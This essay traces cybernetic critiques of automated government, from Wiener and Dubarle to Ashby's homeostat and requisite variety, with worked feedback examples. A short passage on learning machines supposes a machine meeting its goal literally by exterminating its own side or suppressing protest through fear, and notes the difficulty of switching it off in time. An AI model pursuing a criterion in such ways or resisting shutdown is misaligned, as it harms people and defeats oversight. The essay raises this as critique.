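# Cybernetic critiques of automated governance that optimises for stability

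## Feedback, stability and growth: the basic ideas

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. Its central idea is feedback, in which information about the result of one action steers the next. The mathematician Norbert Wiener coined the English word "cybernetics" in 1947, from the Greek for a steersman. Asaro points out in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that Wiener did not know the physicist André-Marie Ampère had already used the French *cybernétique* for the science of government.

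Writers on cybernetics soon returned to government. A state that can measure its society, compare the figures with a goal and correct the difference works in outline like a thermostat, and machines might do part of the work. Since 1948 Wiener and many later critics have warned that such a government could hold society steady but hinder its growth. Growth here means an increase in a society's capacities, variety or structure, not just in its economic output. Whether the warning is right depends a good deal on how the feedback loop works and on what "steady" means.

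### The feedback loop

A sensor measures a variable. A controller compares the reading with a set point, which is the target value for the variable, and acts to shrink the gap. This action changes the variable, and the sensor measures it again, which closes the loop. In a house, the thermostat's thermometer is the sensor, the number on the dial is the set point, and the furnace carries out the controller's action.

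Wiener (1948), in *Cybernetics*, discussed the thermostat alongside James Watt's governor for steam engines. In the governor, two weighted balls hang from a spinning shaft. When the engine speeds up, they swing outward and close the steam valve through a linkage; when it slows, they drop and the valve opens. Both devices use negative feedback, which acts against any departure from the goal. This is useful in practice because it works even when nobody knows what caused the departure. A heavier load slows the engine, the valve opens further and the speed recovers, although no part of the machine has measured the load.

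Positive feedback amplifies a deviation, as when interest on a debt itself bears interest. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) distinguishes positive feedback, in which the returning signal adds to the original input, from negative feedback, in which it restrains outputs that would otherwise overshoot the goal. Engineers often treat positive feedback as a fault, but it can also build structure, a process the anthropologist Magoroh Maruyama later called morphogenesis.

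The 1943 paper makes the larger claim that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. A clock runs in good order but has no purpose of its own, because it moves towards no final state. A target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose, because signals from the target correct its course. This definition allows the target to move, and some later critics of feedback overlook that Rosenblueth and his colleagues thought continuous feedback was most useful when the goal moves.

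### Homeostasis, from the body to the machine

The biological idea is older. In 1878 the French physiologist Claude Bernard wrote that the fixity of the *milieu intérieur*, the fluid environment that bathes the tissues, is the condition of a free and independent life. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, stresses that the inner stability comes first and makes the freedom possible. A mammal's steady body temperature, for example, lets it stay active in winter. Stability in Bernard's account serves freedom, so anyone who applies the comparison to government ought to ask what stability leaves people free to do.

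Walter Cannon, a physiologist at Harvard, coined the word homeostasis in 1926 for the way a body keeps certain variables within limits by continual adjustment while conditions change. *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024) reports that he gave blood glucose a common range of 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre, with a margin of safety that reached down to 45 before serious symptoms appeared. By his figures, body temperature moves between 36.3 and 37.3 °C in a normal day and becomes dangerous at 42 to 43 °C, when certain proteins in nerve cells coagulate. In a 1932 book, Cannon cautioned that the word does not imply "something set and immobile, a stagnation" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Homeostasis Quotes*). The same book has a part on society, *Relations of biological and social homeostasis*, which applied the idea beyond the body before cybernetics had a name.

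Rosenblueth, who had worked with Cannon, brought these ideas to Wiener. Wiener then described the body's inner economy as an assembly of thermostats, governors and automatic chemical controls. McCulloch, a leading figure in the early cybernetics meetings, recalled that the meetings began chiefly because Wiener and his friends had shown how to apply feedback to regulation "from steam engines to human societies".

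Bechtel and Bich argue that the cyberneticists narrowed homeostasis to negative feedback around a set point, and that the textbooks followed them. Some of Cannon's mechanisms involve no comparison with a target. For example, surplus glucose flows into loose tissue under the skin and around the muscles, and flows back when the level in the blood drops. Where the idea of a set point does apply, the set point often moves. Fever raises the temperature that an animal's body maintains, and hibernation lowers it. In 1988 Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer proposed the term allostasis, "stability through change", for the way a body adjusts many variables together to meet a demand. Romanovsky, who works on body temperature, doubts that the brain contains any single reference value for it and prefers to speak of a balance point among several independent loops.

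Bardin and Ferrari (2022), in *Governing progress*, object that homeostasis, when used as a model for society, allows adjustment only within established goals and never opens those goals to question. Fever is only a partial counterexample, because the body changes its temperature set point to serve survival, a goal it does not revise. The objection therefore holds against a model of politics with one fixed goal, but it is too strong as a description of regulation, which can change its targets quite freely at every level below that goal.

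### Four meanings of stability

Much of the dispute depends on what "stability" means. It can mean a constant value, such as a price that does not move. It can also mean that a value returns after a shock, even if it wanders for a while first. The Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary entry *Stability* includes this sense and adds that the state of balance may itself be an endlessly repeated motion. A third meaning is survival, which requires certain quantities to stay within limits. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called these quantities essential variables, and Di Paolo (2006) counts behaviour as adaptive when it helps to keep them within their limits. In politics, "stability" often means that the same constitution, party or ruling group stays in place.

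An argument about one of these need not hold for another. Blood glucose rises and falls all day, so its value is not constant, and the animal survives very well. A variable can be certain to return to normal eventually and still kill the system by crossing a limit on the way. A country can replace its government every few years while its water supply never fails; a ruling group can sit through a famine. Showing that organisms die without homeostasis therefore gives no support to a regime that wants to stay in office. Nor does the harm that such a regime does count against steady hospital funding. (The ecologist C. S. Holling's resilience, the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to a different way of working, is a further notion that people often confuse with a constant value.)

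Wiener distinguished survival from political order. He thought large societies had too little homeostasis, and that free competition did not supply it because a market with many players is a game of shifting coalitions and betrayals that ends in cycles of boom and failure. Small, close communities did better, since a man who habitually took advantage of his neighbours would face their disapproval until he had to leave, though this form of regulation is rather suffocating. In his view, the most important force against homeostasis in large communities was that people seeking money and power controlled the means of communication. On that account, an entrenched elite is a failure of social homeostasis, even though a political commentator might call the country stable.

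### A worked example

Reasoning about feedback in words alone easily goes wrong. *Modelling the behaviour of physiological processes* (2026) makes the stronger claim that nobody can understand a feedback system without numerical analysis. A very small model is enough for the question here.

Suppose that an index of the trained nurses in a region starts at 100 and would rise by 2 each period if the authorities left it alone. After 50 periods it would reach 200. Now add a controller with its set point at 100. Each period it removes half of the current gap, by closing training places when the index is too high and opening them when it is too low:

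x(t+1) = x(t) + 2 − 0.5 (x(t) − 100)

At 100 there is no gap, so the index rises to 102. The gap is now 2, so the controller takes 1 off the next rise of 2 and the index reaches 103, then 103.5, then 103.75. It settles at 104, where the gap is 4 and the correction, which is half the gap, cancels the natural rise of 2.

The figure of 104 is a balance point that nobody chose, rather like Romanovsky's, so an observer who saw only the steady figure would guess the goal wrongly. Control engineers call the remaining gap a steady-state error. The course notes *PI control* show how to eliminate it with a controller that also responds to the sum of past gaps. This controller would bring the nurses back to exactly 100. It is better by the engineer's standard, but it would remove even the four points of growth that the cruder controller allows.

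If an epidemic lowers the index by 20 points, from 104 to 84, the next four readings are 94, 99, 101.5 and 102.75. If a good new college instead raises it by 20 points, to 124, the next four are 114, 109, 106.5 and 105.25. In both cases, only about 0.6 of the 20 points remains after five periods. The rule uses only the size and direction of the gap, not its cause, so the controller removes the useful rise as quickly as it repairs the harmful fall.

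Then change one thing. Let the set point itself rise by 2 each period, and keep the same controller with the same strength.

| Period | No control | Set point fixed at 100 | Set point rising by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 102 | 102 | 102 |
| 2 | 104 | 103 | 104 |
| 5 | 110 | 103.9 | 110 |
| 10 | 120 | 104.0 | 120 |
| 50 | 200 | 104.0 | 200 |

The index now follows the growth exactly, because the gap is zero at the start and stays there. The fixed goal, rather than feedback itself, blocked growth. As long as the loop is stable, the gap settles at (*d* − *v*)/*k*, where *d* is the natural rise per period, *v* is the rise in the set point and *k* is the share of the gap that the controller removes. From then on the index rises by *v* each period, whatever *d* may be, so whoever sets the target determines the long-run rate of growth. If the set point climbs by 1, the index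 rises by 1 per period and sits 2 points above target. If it climbs by 3, the index rises by 3 and sits 2 points below.

But a set point that rises on schedule only makes room for the growth that planners expected. If the new college adds its 20 points during the rise, the controller still halves the surplus every period until it has gone. To keep the unexpected gain, someone has to notice it, judge it good and raise the set point for that reason. This is goal-changing feedback, which leads a system to revise its aims as well as its actions.

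In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) insisted on distinguishing between a machine changing its state under its own internal drive and a machine changing its whole way of behaving because an outside factor has altered a parameter. The index moving from 84 to 94 is a change of state, whereas a new rule for the set point is a change of parameter and, in this model, has to come from outside the loop. In a government, the outside factor is whoever has the authority to alter the target. Ashby used the term "ultrastability" for systems that can change their own internal rules when their essential variables leave their limits.

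The strength of the correction matters too. A larger *k* shrinks the steady gap behind a fixed target, from 4 points at half strength to 2 at full strength, which makes stronger correction tempting, but it can also make the index overshoot after a shock. Each period, the distance from the settling point is multiplied by 1 − *k*. If *k* is 1.5, the controller corrects by more than the gap, and a surplus of 20 becomes a shortfall of 10, then a surplus of 5, so the swings die away. If *k* is 2, the swings continue at the same size. If *k* is 2.2, the sequence runs 20, −24, 28.8, −34.6, and each correction leaves the index further from the settling point than it was before.

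Wiener knew this as hunting, the wild oscillation of a ship's rudder when its control is too abrupt. He and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any illness caused similar oscillation in people. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which often results from injury to the cerebellum. A patient with this tremor who reaches for a glass swings past it, then back too far, until the water spills.

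Delay lowers the the size of correction at which swings start to grow. In the model, that limit is twice the gap when the controller acts on current figures, but only the gap itself when it acts on the previous period's figure. Official statistics are always somewhat late, so a ministry may be closer to the limit than its officials think.

Leaving some variation alone, or even adding it, can also be useful. In another of Wiener's examples, a driver on an icy road gives the steering wheel small, quick turns to learn how slippery the surface is, keeping them too slight to cause a serious skid. A controller that removed all variation from the nursing index would lose similar information about how the system responds, including the evidence that the new college worked.

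### The range of automated governance

Machines can gradually take over a feedback loop. Wiener described a railway signalman who pulls levers and watches telltales, indicators in the tower that show whether the distant switches have moved. Interlocks prevent some of the more disastrous combinations of levers, but the signalman is still a link in the feedback chain, whereas a thermostat works without a person in the loop.

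In automated governance, a public authority hands part of its feedback loop to a formal procedure or a machine. That part may be measuring the population, comparing the figures with a goal, choosing a response or carrying it out. Statistical planning counts, even when clerks do it on paper, if a formula turns last year's returns into next year's quotas. So do programs that score welfare claims or direct police patrols, language models that advise officials, and AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. A table of statistics that a parliament reads and debates does not count, because no procedure ties the numbers to an action. People normally still choose the goal, though not always openly. Developers who train a program to predict one outcome rather than another often set a goal for the agency that uses it.

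## Wiener and Dubarle on the governing machine, 1948 to 1964

The first public argument about automated government began two months after the first edition of Wiener's *Cybernetics* appeared, when a French reviewer used the book to imagine a machine that would govern. The book's last chapter deals with society. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead had urged Wiener to give much of his energy to social and economic problems. He agreed with them that communication holds a society together and that feedback runs all through it, but he doubted that cybernetics could do much about "the present diseases of society".

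### Why Wiener doubted social control

Wiener's picture of the market as a game of shifting coalitions came from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had published the standard work on it in 1944. The theory often gives a definite best line of play for two players, but usually not for three or more.

Suppose three traders have to divide £300 by majority vote. Two agree to take £150 each. The third, left with nothing, offers one of the pair £200 and keeps £100. The abandoned partner can then win over the third trader by offering £150. The bargaining can go on forever, because any division leaves some pair who could both do better. If the players tire of this and agree to live in peace, Wiener added, the largest reward goes to whoever breaks the agreement at the right moment.

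Wiener concluded that such a system has "no homeostasis whatever", a stronger claim than the theory supports. The traders are dividing a fixed sum and lose nothing by making offers. Ten thousand wheat growers cannot form a coalition so easily, and a shortage of wheat raises its price, which normally brings more wheat to market the following year through ordinary negative feedback. Wiener's argument is much better where a few large players can strike bargains, as in a cartel or a parliament without a majority.

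Wiener admitted that real people are seldom so clever or so ruthless, but he did not find this very reassuring. The fool, his name for a player who neglects his own interests, is about as predictable as a rat in a maze, and knaves can use radio ratings, straw votes and opinion samples to find out which lies will sell a brand of cigarettes or a candidate. Wiener thought the state was "stupider than most of its components". People who wanted money and power controlled the press and radio, so the information that could correct a government passed through people with a stake in it.

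Wiener also had a technical objection, that good statistics need long runs under nearly constant conditions, which society does not provide. Steel figures from before and after the Bessemer process do not really belong to one series, nor do venereal disease figures from before and after the drug salvarsan. Observers also disturb what they measure, so an investigation of the stock market is likely to upset it. Wiener was harsher in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he argued that the rules of the economic game are revised about every ten years and that precise formulas for such loosely defined quantities are a sham. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to build a social thermostat, because the measurements are unreliable and the society being regulated keeps changing.

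Some of Wiener's friends hoped that the methods of natural science would soon give people control over society. He compared them to the mice who planned to bell the cat, and asked who would keep ruthless people from taking power again. In 1947 he saw "a very slight hope" that better understanding would outweigh cybernetics' contribution to the concentration of power.

### Dubarle's machine, step by step

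Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a strong interest in logic, reviewed *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the earliest reactions in the general press anywhere. The review appeared so soon partly because the Paris publisher Hermann had commissioned the book and issued it jointly with the American edition. *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by the French activist group Pièces et main d'œuvre, reprints the whole article. The French text differs in places from the translation most English readers know.

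Dubarle began with machines that already existed or seemed close to being built. A new calculator could calculate a shell's path in thirty seconds, less time than the shell took to land, while a skilled person needed at least two days. Anti-aircraft predictors estimated where a plane would be next. Engineers could imagine machines that ran a postal cheque office or beat an average chess player. All of these machines gathered data, worked methodically through a set problem and produced a solution, which they could carry out if necessary.

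Dubarle imagined a machine that would collect information on production and markets, then work out the most probable course of events given the average psychology of the population and the measures open to the authorities. Wiener's translation refers to "quantities which it is possible to measure", but the French, *mesures qu'il est possible de prendre*, more naturally means steps that a government could take. The difference matters because a machine that compares the likely results of different policies is already part of a control loop, rather than only an observer of society. Dubarle went on to imagine a state apparatus that covered the whole system of political decisions, either in a world of many states or under a single world government.

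Human affairs have only probable values, so the machine would have to reason in probabilities. Dubarle took the anti-aircraft predictor as proof that this could work. The analogy is weak because companies and citizens can change course far more freely than pilots can. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) explained that a pilot who turns too sharply loses consciousness, and that training and the plane's controls produce regular habits even in evasion. If pilots could turn in any way they liked, even a skilled gunner could not predict where the plane would be when the shell arrived.

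Dubarle argued that if a machine can find a good chess move, it can also, at least within limits, find a favourable policy decision, because government resembles a game in von Neumann's sense, although one with incomplete rules, a fairly large number of leading players and a great deal of data. But chess has an agreed definition of winning, and Dubarle gave none for government. Wiener later made the general point that a machine can learn a task only if there is a clear criterion of success. Otherwise the game is like the croquet in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen changes the rules as she pleases.

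The machine would make the state *le meneur le plus avisé*, the shrewdest leader of play, on each particular level, and the sole supreme co-ordinator of everyone's partial decisions. Wiener's translation, "best-informed player", shifts the emphasis from judgement to data. The state could then always offer any other player a choice between almost immediate ruin and co-operation with the plan, without using violence from outside the game. Dubarle remarked that lovers of the *meilleur des mondes* had something to dream about, alluding to the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. The allusion is lost in the English translation.

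He asserted the dilemma without arguing for it. Superior calculation doesn't always win. At noughts and crosses, even the most powerful computer can only draw against a careful child. With more than two players, the others may also combine against the leader, as the traders did. The state could force the choice only if it already controlled something the others needed, such as credit, licences or food, and its power would then come at least as much from that control as from the machine.

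### Rules that change during play

Dubarle thought that the governing machine was, perhaps fortunately, still some way off. One obstacle was the volume of data. The other was that the rules of human affairs change over time, partly because play creates new situations and partly because the players constantly react to the results. His example was the Gallup poll's failure to foresee Harry Truman's victory in the 1948 American presidential election. The example fits only loosely, since a poll can also fail because voters decide late or the sample is poor. But the difficulty is real, and Wiener had met the same one in economic statistics.

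As far as Dubarle could tell, only two conditions would produce "stabilization in the mathematical sense". In the first, most players are unaware enough for the skilled players to exploit them, and the skilled players may even organise a way to paralyse the consciousness of the masses. In the second, people have enough goodwill to leave matters to one or a few leaders and grant those leaders arbitrary privileges to keep the game stable. He called this a hard lesson of cold mathematics, but his article contains no theorem or model, and even a very simple model gives a different result.

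Imagine that a city publishes a daily forecast of the share of drivers who will use a new bridge. Without a forecast, 80 per cent would use it. Each percentage point in the published forecast puts off half a point of drivers, who expect a queue:

actual share = 80 − 0.5 × forecast

If the city forecasts that 80 per cent of drivers will use the bridge, only 40 per cent do. If it then publishes each day's result as the next day's forecast, the figures run 80, 40, 60, 50, 55 and settle near 53.3, where forecast and result agree. The forecast then comes true even if every driver knows it and how the city made it, and no driver has to obey it.

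If drivers react so strongly that each extra point in the forecast deters more than one point of traffic, a correct forecast still exists, but daily corrections swing the forecast further away from it, much as an over-strong controller does. If drivers' habits change while the city is still learning them, no fixed forecast will stay correct. Dubarle had this last case in mind when he made the rules depend on time.

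His difficulty therefore remains, but his two conditions do not follow from it. Ignorance and deference can keep people's reactions steady, but so might a public rule that people have reason to accept, with a known procedure for changing it. The conditions make more sense as a warning that a government that depends on forecasts stands to gain from an unaware or submissive population. If its citizens learn something new and begin to act differently, officials will first see this as an error in the figures.

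Dubarle closed by describing a vast world state in which deliberate injustice might be the only possible condition for the "statistical happiness of the masses". He advised the cyberneticists to add some serious anthropologists and perhaps a philosopher to their teams.

### Dubarle's retreat and the later life of the phrase

Dubarle soon became much calmer. In September 1950 the Catholic review *Esprit* devoted an issue to cybernetics. Its editor, Albert Béguin, discussed the governing machine in an editorial on the age of robots and attacked technocrats who wanted to lead societies by measurable efficiency alone. Triclot recounts that Dubarle wrote in the same issue that the resources for a scientifically effective government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. Dubarle remained interested in the mathematics of human affairs, and in the early 1960s he took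 part in a Paris seminar on the mathematical study of political and strategic problems.

Triclot reads the governing machine of 1948 as a reflection of French computing. Louis Couffignal, who led the main French project, modelled his calculator on the division of labour in an office of human calculators. It had no stored program, and work on it stopped in 1952. Dubarle likewise pictured office machinery on an enormous scale, and largely missed the idea of a universal machine, which can carry out any computation given the right program. Triclot traces about half of the machines in the review to Couffignal, so his explanation of where Dubarle got his picture is persuasive, but it does not establish whether the picture was wrong. In *Esprit*, too, Dubarle retreated on what was feasible and how soon, but did not change his political point about ignorance and deference.

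In 1980 the French writer Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the national school for senior officials, returned to "governing machines" in *Le Monde*. He reported that the average French person now appeared in two hundred files. He wrote that people still framed every question the computers answered, and that the machines made their owners more effective but not wiser. He feared that officials would hide behind them. Pièces et main d'œuvre later linked Dubarle and Kalfon to the electronic passes of 2021, which admitted people to public places on a green signal and kept them out on a red one. The comparison is rather loose, because a pass checks one condition at a door, while Dubarle's machine would have predicted behaviour and chosen the policy.

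### Wiener's reply

Wiener called the review "very penetrating" and translated a long passage from it, but he mainly feared that a person or group would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He thought the machine was much too crude to act with independent purpose and take control by itself. Leaders might even do without the machines and use political techniques "as narrow and indifferent to human possibility" as if an engineer had designed them.

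This second possibility widens the argument because, for Wiener, an army, bureau or corporation that uses people as cogs and levers is a machine, whatever its parts are made of. In the 1954 edition of the book, he wrote that a sort of governing machine was already at work on both sides of the Cold War. He meant a mechanical technique, drawn from game theory and used by a machine-like group of policy-makers, rather than a computer.

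Wiener thought the machine's great weakness was that it could not yet take account of the wide range of probability in human life. He argued that machine rule presupposes a society where individuals hardly differ any more, which he described as the last stages of increasing entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. Fortunately, he wrote, we have not reached such a state.

The reassurance is weaker than it sounds, because a ruler whose machine cannot cope with varied people may wait for a better machine or make the people less varied. Present-day AI systems that argue with each person separately are already far less crude than anything Wiener had in mind. Wiener's remarks on cigarettes and candidates describe how making people less varied might begin. They also bring him close to Dubarle's first condition, since unaware people and interchangeable people are both easy to forecast.

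Wiener thought that a society is protected by "know-what", by which people decide what their purposes are to be. He found it scarce in the United States, where newspapers were full of American "know-how". His example was an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but was interested only in its mechanism, not its music. In a feedback loop, people use know-what to choose the set point and know-how to bring the variable to it.

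### The ant state and the feedback of policies

The same book has Wiener's fullest argument that a rigid order holds people back. He aimed it at fascists, and at admirers of efficiency who would like to bind each person from childhood to a fixed function. Ants live more or less like this, and he argued that this is largely because of their anatomy. An insect's outer skeleton cannot grow, so the animal sheds it several times before adulthood and rebuilds much of its body, including its nervous system, which means little memory can survive. Air reaches the tissues by diffusion along fine tubes, and diffusion takes four times as long in a tube twice the length, so insects have to stay small and have little room for a complicated nervous system. The adult must therefore behave correctly from the start, on instructions built into its body.

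Human beings develop slowly and learn for a long time. A mouse breeds after about a twelfth of its life, whereas a human reaches puberty after a fifth and may spend as much as 40 per cent of life learning. A state that assigns roles permanently wastes this capacity to learn. People who repeat the same function never learn what else they could do, so the community has fewer ways to respond when conditions change and is less likely to last. Wiener said that such a community would run at "much less than half-steam".

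The argument depends on changing conditions, which Wiener describes in his history. One of Columbus's sailors would have been useful aboard Admiral Farragut's ships in the nineteenth century, and a Roman cattleman could have driven longhorns across Texas. Most people have experienced fast and repeated change for only a few centuries. Permanent roles may therefore have limited adaptation only slightly in an ancient society, but much more in a modern one.

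The biology is the weaker part of Wiener's argument. Foraging ants remember routes and landmarks, so they learn more than he allowed. He had also written in *Cybernetics* that the beehive acts in "a very variable, adapted, organized unison" because its members communicate. If a colony of fairly rigid individuals can adapt as a whole, fixed roles alone do not prove that a society will adapt badly.

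Wiener also argues, as his case requires, that a fixed human hierarchy blocks communication. Officials who only send orders down may base their policy on a complete misunderstanding of facts that their subordinates know. During the American Revolution, orders for two British armies to meet at Saratoga never left England because of carelessness, and General Burgoyne's force met disaster. A proper exchange of reports would have exposed the mistake. A businessman who surrounds himself with yes-men cuts off his reports in much the same way.

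Reports from below can correct single actions, but they can also change the general method in light of past performance, which Wiener called a "feedback of policies". A rat in a maze, for example, has to find out whether its whole plan of running succeeded, not just whether it took the last corner well. The Philips company in the Netherlands had built a telephone system on this principle. An ordinary exchange treated a number that a customer rang every day the same as one the customer had never rung. The Philips system kept a record of past calls and gave better service to the frequent ones, which Wiener was willing to call learning.

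This kind of feedback can change the method but not the aim. The exchange still works towards quick and cheap connections, however it rearranges them. A ministry trying to keep its number of nurses at 100 might discover that closing training places worked badly and switch to a method that held the number there more efficiently. Asking whether 100 is the right number requires goal-changing feedback, which in Wiener's scheme is a matter of know-what and stays with people.

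### Learning machines and literal wishes

Around 1960, when programs that learned had become a practical matter, Wiener's attention turned to them. He published a warning in the journal *Science* in 1960, under the title *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, added a chapter on learning machines to *Cybernetics* in 1961 and went over the ground again in *God and Golem, Inc.*

Wiener's main example was a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. It scored each possible move by weighted features, such as the number of pieces and their mobility. It periodically reviewed past games and adjusted the weights so that positions common in winning games scored higher. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat Samuel fairly consistently. Samuel was no expert, and with more practice he beat it again, but for a time Wiener had a clear case of a machine behaving in ways its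 maker had not foreseen.

People often told Wiener that learning machines could pose no new danger because we can always turn them off. He answered that someone has to know that the danger point has come to do this in time. Building the machine does not guarantee this knowledge, and the machine's speed leaves little time to acquire it.

The other danger lies in the instruction given to the machine. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a father uses a magic talisman to wish for a sum of money. His son dies in an accident at work, and the employer pays the father exactly that sum. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener had applied the story to machines that cannot learn, which would be completely literal-minded, and had warned separately that learning machines might make decisions we would never accept. By 1961 he called the learning machines literal-minded too. A machine can have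 both faults, because it can apply its criterion exactly as written and still meet it in ways nobody expected. A machine that had learned from war games to pursue victory would do so even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmers had included survival in the definition of victory.

The same reasoning applies to a government that asks such a machine for stability. If the criterion is a low number of protests, a policy that frightens people into silence scores as well as one that removes their grievance, and may score better because fear reduces protests faster.

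Wiener offered some remedies. People who pursue a wish normally compare each intermediate result with what they expected, and can turn back. He wanted to keep this feedback running through human beings, and thought it very dangerous to build that feedback into a machine that nobody could inspect until the end. For translation, he proposed that a machine suggest several versions of a sentence and an expert choose among them. He expected that a medical machine with a closed, permanent policy would sooner or later cause a good deal of illness and many deaths. He considered fail-safe devices useful only against dangers that someone had already recognised.

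Wiener also saw why people might not want these precautions. Some "gadget worshipers" admire a machine because it lets them shift responsibility for a disastrous decision elsewhere. An official with that motive who is assigned to review the machine's outputs can approve every one, and so provide no safeguard.

*God and Golem, Inc.* extends the criticism to homeostasis itself. The philosopher Gilbert Simondon had already complained in the 1950s that Wiener gave it too large a place in politics. Wiener now wrote that societies must sooner or later reconsider the basis of homeostasis. Science helps to keep a community in balance, but he thought each generation or so had to judge that help afresh. He accused both sides in the Cold War of trying to make the ideas of a long-past period permanent, since Marx had lived in the middle of the first industrial revolution and Adam Smith earlier still.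 When he argued this in the Moscow journal *Voprosy Filosofii* in 1961, a considerably longer Marxist rebuttal appeared beside his article. He had no doubt that an American audience would have reacted similarly. He thought any form of rigidity was deadly, and that replacing one fixed pattern with its opposite would not regulate a society. He did not say how a society could tell that its old basis had failed.

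## Ashby's theory of regulation and the cost of stable outcomes

Unlike Wiener, W. Ross Ashby had a test for when a system's old way of working has failed. It has failed when one of the system's essential variables, the quantities on which its survival depends, goes outside its limits. Ashby worked at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, and wanted to know how a brain that obeys ordinary physics can learn to behave better. He built a machine to show that a mechanism could learn in this way.

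### The homeostat

The British Library (2016) dates Ashby's first notebook entry on the homeostat to 19 November 1946 and describes the machine as bulky, somewhat baroque and made from military surplus parts. In *Volume 11 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, Ashby (1948) recorded "Homeostat works" close to a note on unstable equilibrium in a country, so he was already thinking about societies as well as brains. Time's *Science* section compared the machine to four storage batteries in a square. Ashby thought it was the closest thing to a synthetic human brain that anyone had yet designed.

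*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) gives the fullest description of the homeostat. Each of its four units carried a magnet on a pivot. A wire on the magnet dipped into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and picked up a voltage that depended on the magnet's angle. The unit sent the other three a current roughly proportional to that angle. The currents it received from them passed through coils and pushed its own magnet one way or the other, so every magnet affected every other. Depending on the strength and direction set for these pushes, the magnets either came to rest at the centre and returned there when Ashby moved them, or swung away faster and faster.

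Ashby then added a second feedback loop. Each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions, and each position set the strength and direction of the incoming currents to different values, which he took from a table of random numbers. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the switch stepped from position to position until the magnet came back. The four switches offered 390,625 combinations.

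In one test, Ashby let a single unit feed back into itself and reversed the connection, so that its corrections pushed the magnet the wrong way. The magnet ran past its limit, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to bring it back. He reversed the connection again. This time three settings failed and the fourth worked. With two units, he reversed the first unit's effect on the second, and the switch eventually reached a setting that reversed the second's effect on the first, which cancelled his interference.

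This ability is ultrastability. The first loop corrects deviations under the present rules, and the second changes the rules, repeatedly if necessary, when the first cannot keep the essential variables within their limits. Ashby compared the homeostat with an aeroplane's automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects the automatic pilot to the wing flaps the wrong way round, it will increase any small roll and keep increasing it. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but would try other connections once the roll became too large.

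In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby explained the switches as a veto. The magnets could also come to rest at the far ends of their swing, but the switches would keep moving there, so the whole machine could settle only with its magnets near the centre. Elections, strikes and courts can do something similar in a state by making it hard for a government to settle while people are hungry. A government that disables them may become stable even though its people are still hungry.

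The machine has limits as a political model. Ashby chose the essential variables and the 45 degrees, and nothing in the homeostat could question them. It revised its methods freely but never its aim, so ultrastability falls short of goal-changing feedback. The alarm must also come early. Ashby noted that in a living thing the change of rules has to begin before the essential variables reach the point of death, and a state that changes course only after a famine has met this condition badly. (The historians Jin Guantao and Liu Qingfeng later applied the idea of ultrastability to imperial China.)

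Random search is also slow. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated a robot controlled by a homeostat and found that adding units lengthened the time it needed. Ashby calculated that fifty switches with 25 positions each have about 10<sup>70</sup> combinations, too many for any machine to try one at a time. But if each switch's setting can be tested separately, 1,250 trials are enough. This favours letting towns or agencies try changes separately, at least where one trial's effects do not spill over into the next.

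### The law of requisite variety

Ashby's other major contribution was a way to measure regulation. Variety is the number of distinguishable states that something can take, and a regulator's job is to keep the variety in the disturbances from reaching the essential variables. He imagined choosing which of two heated water-baths to buy after watching both for a day. The better bath is the one where an observer can learn nothing from the temperature record about the draughts and cold objects that disturbed it.

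Ashby treated regulation as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player picks a row, which is the disturbance. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, which is the response, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. He assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so any one response gives different outcomes for different disturbances.

Suppose a school ministry wants all pupils to reach the same reading standard. The pupils fall into eight groups with different needs, and the ministry has two teaching programmes, A and B. The letters *a* to *h* stand for the standards that pupils reach.

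| Group | Standard under A | Standard under B | Ministry's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *b* | A | *a* |
| 2 | *b* | *a* | B | *a* |
| 3 | *c* | *d* | A | *c* |
| 4 | *d* | *c* | B | *c* |
| 5 | *e* | *f* | A | *e* |
| 6 | *f* | *e* | B | *e* |
| 7 | *g* | *h* | A | *g* |
| 8 | *h* | *g* | B | *g* |

The ministry has chosen as well as it can and still has four standards. Each programme brings at most one group to any given standard, so two programmes bring at most two groups to it, and eight groups need at least four standards. In general, the number of outcomes cannot be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. If *V* is variety measured in logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction:

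*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

This is the law of requisite variety. In logarithms to base 2, the eight groups of pupils (the disturbances) are 3 bits and the two programmes (the responses) are 1 bit, which leaves at least 2 bits, or four outcomes. To get a single outcome, which is 0 bits, the ministry needs either eight programmes or only two groups of pupils.

The law gives a minimum number of results, which may not be reachable. For example, if programme B produced eight standards that A never produced, a second programme would not reduce the number of results. Ashby stressed that no invention could overthrow the law, because it is a fact about how entries can fit in a table. But whether a real case meets his condition has to be checked.

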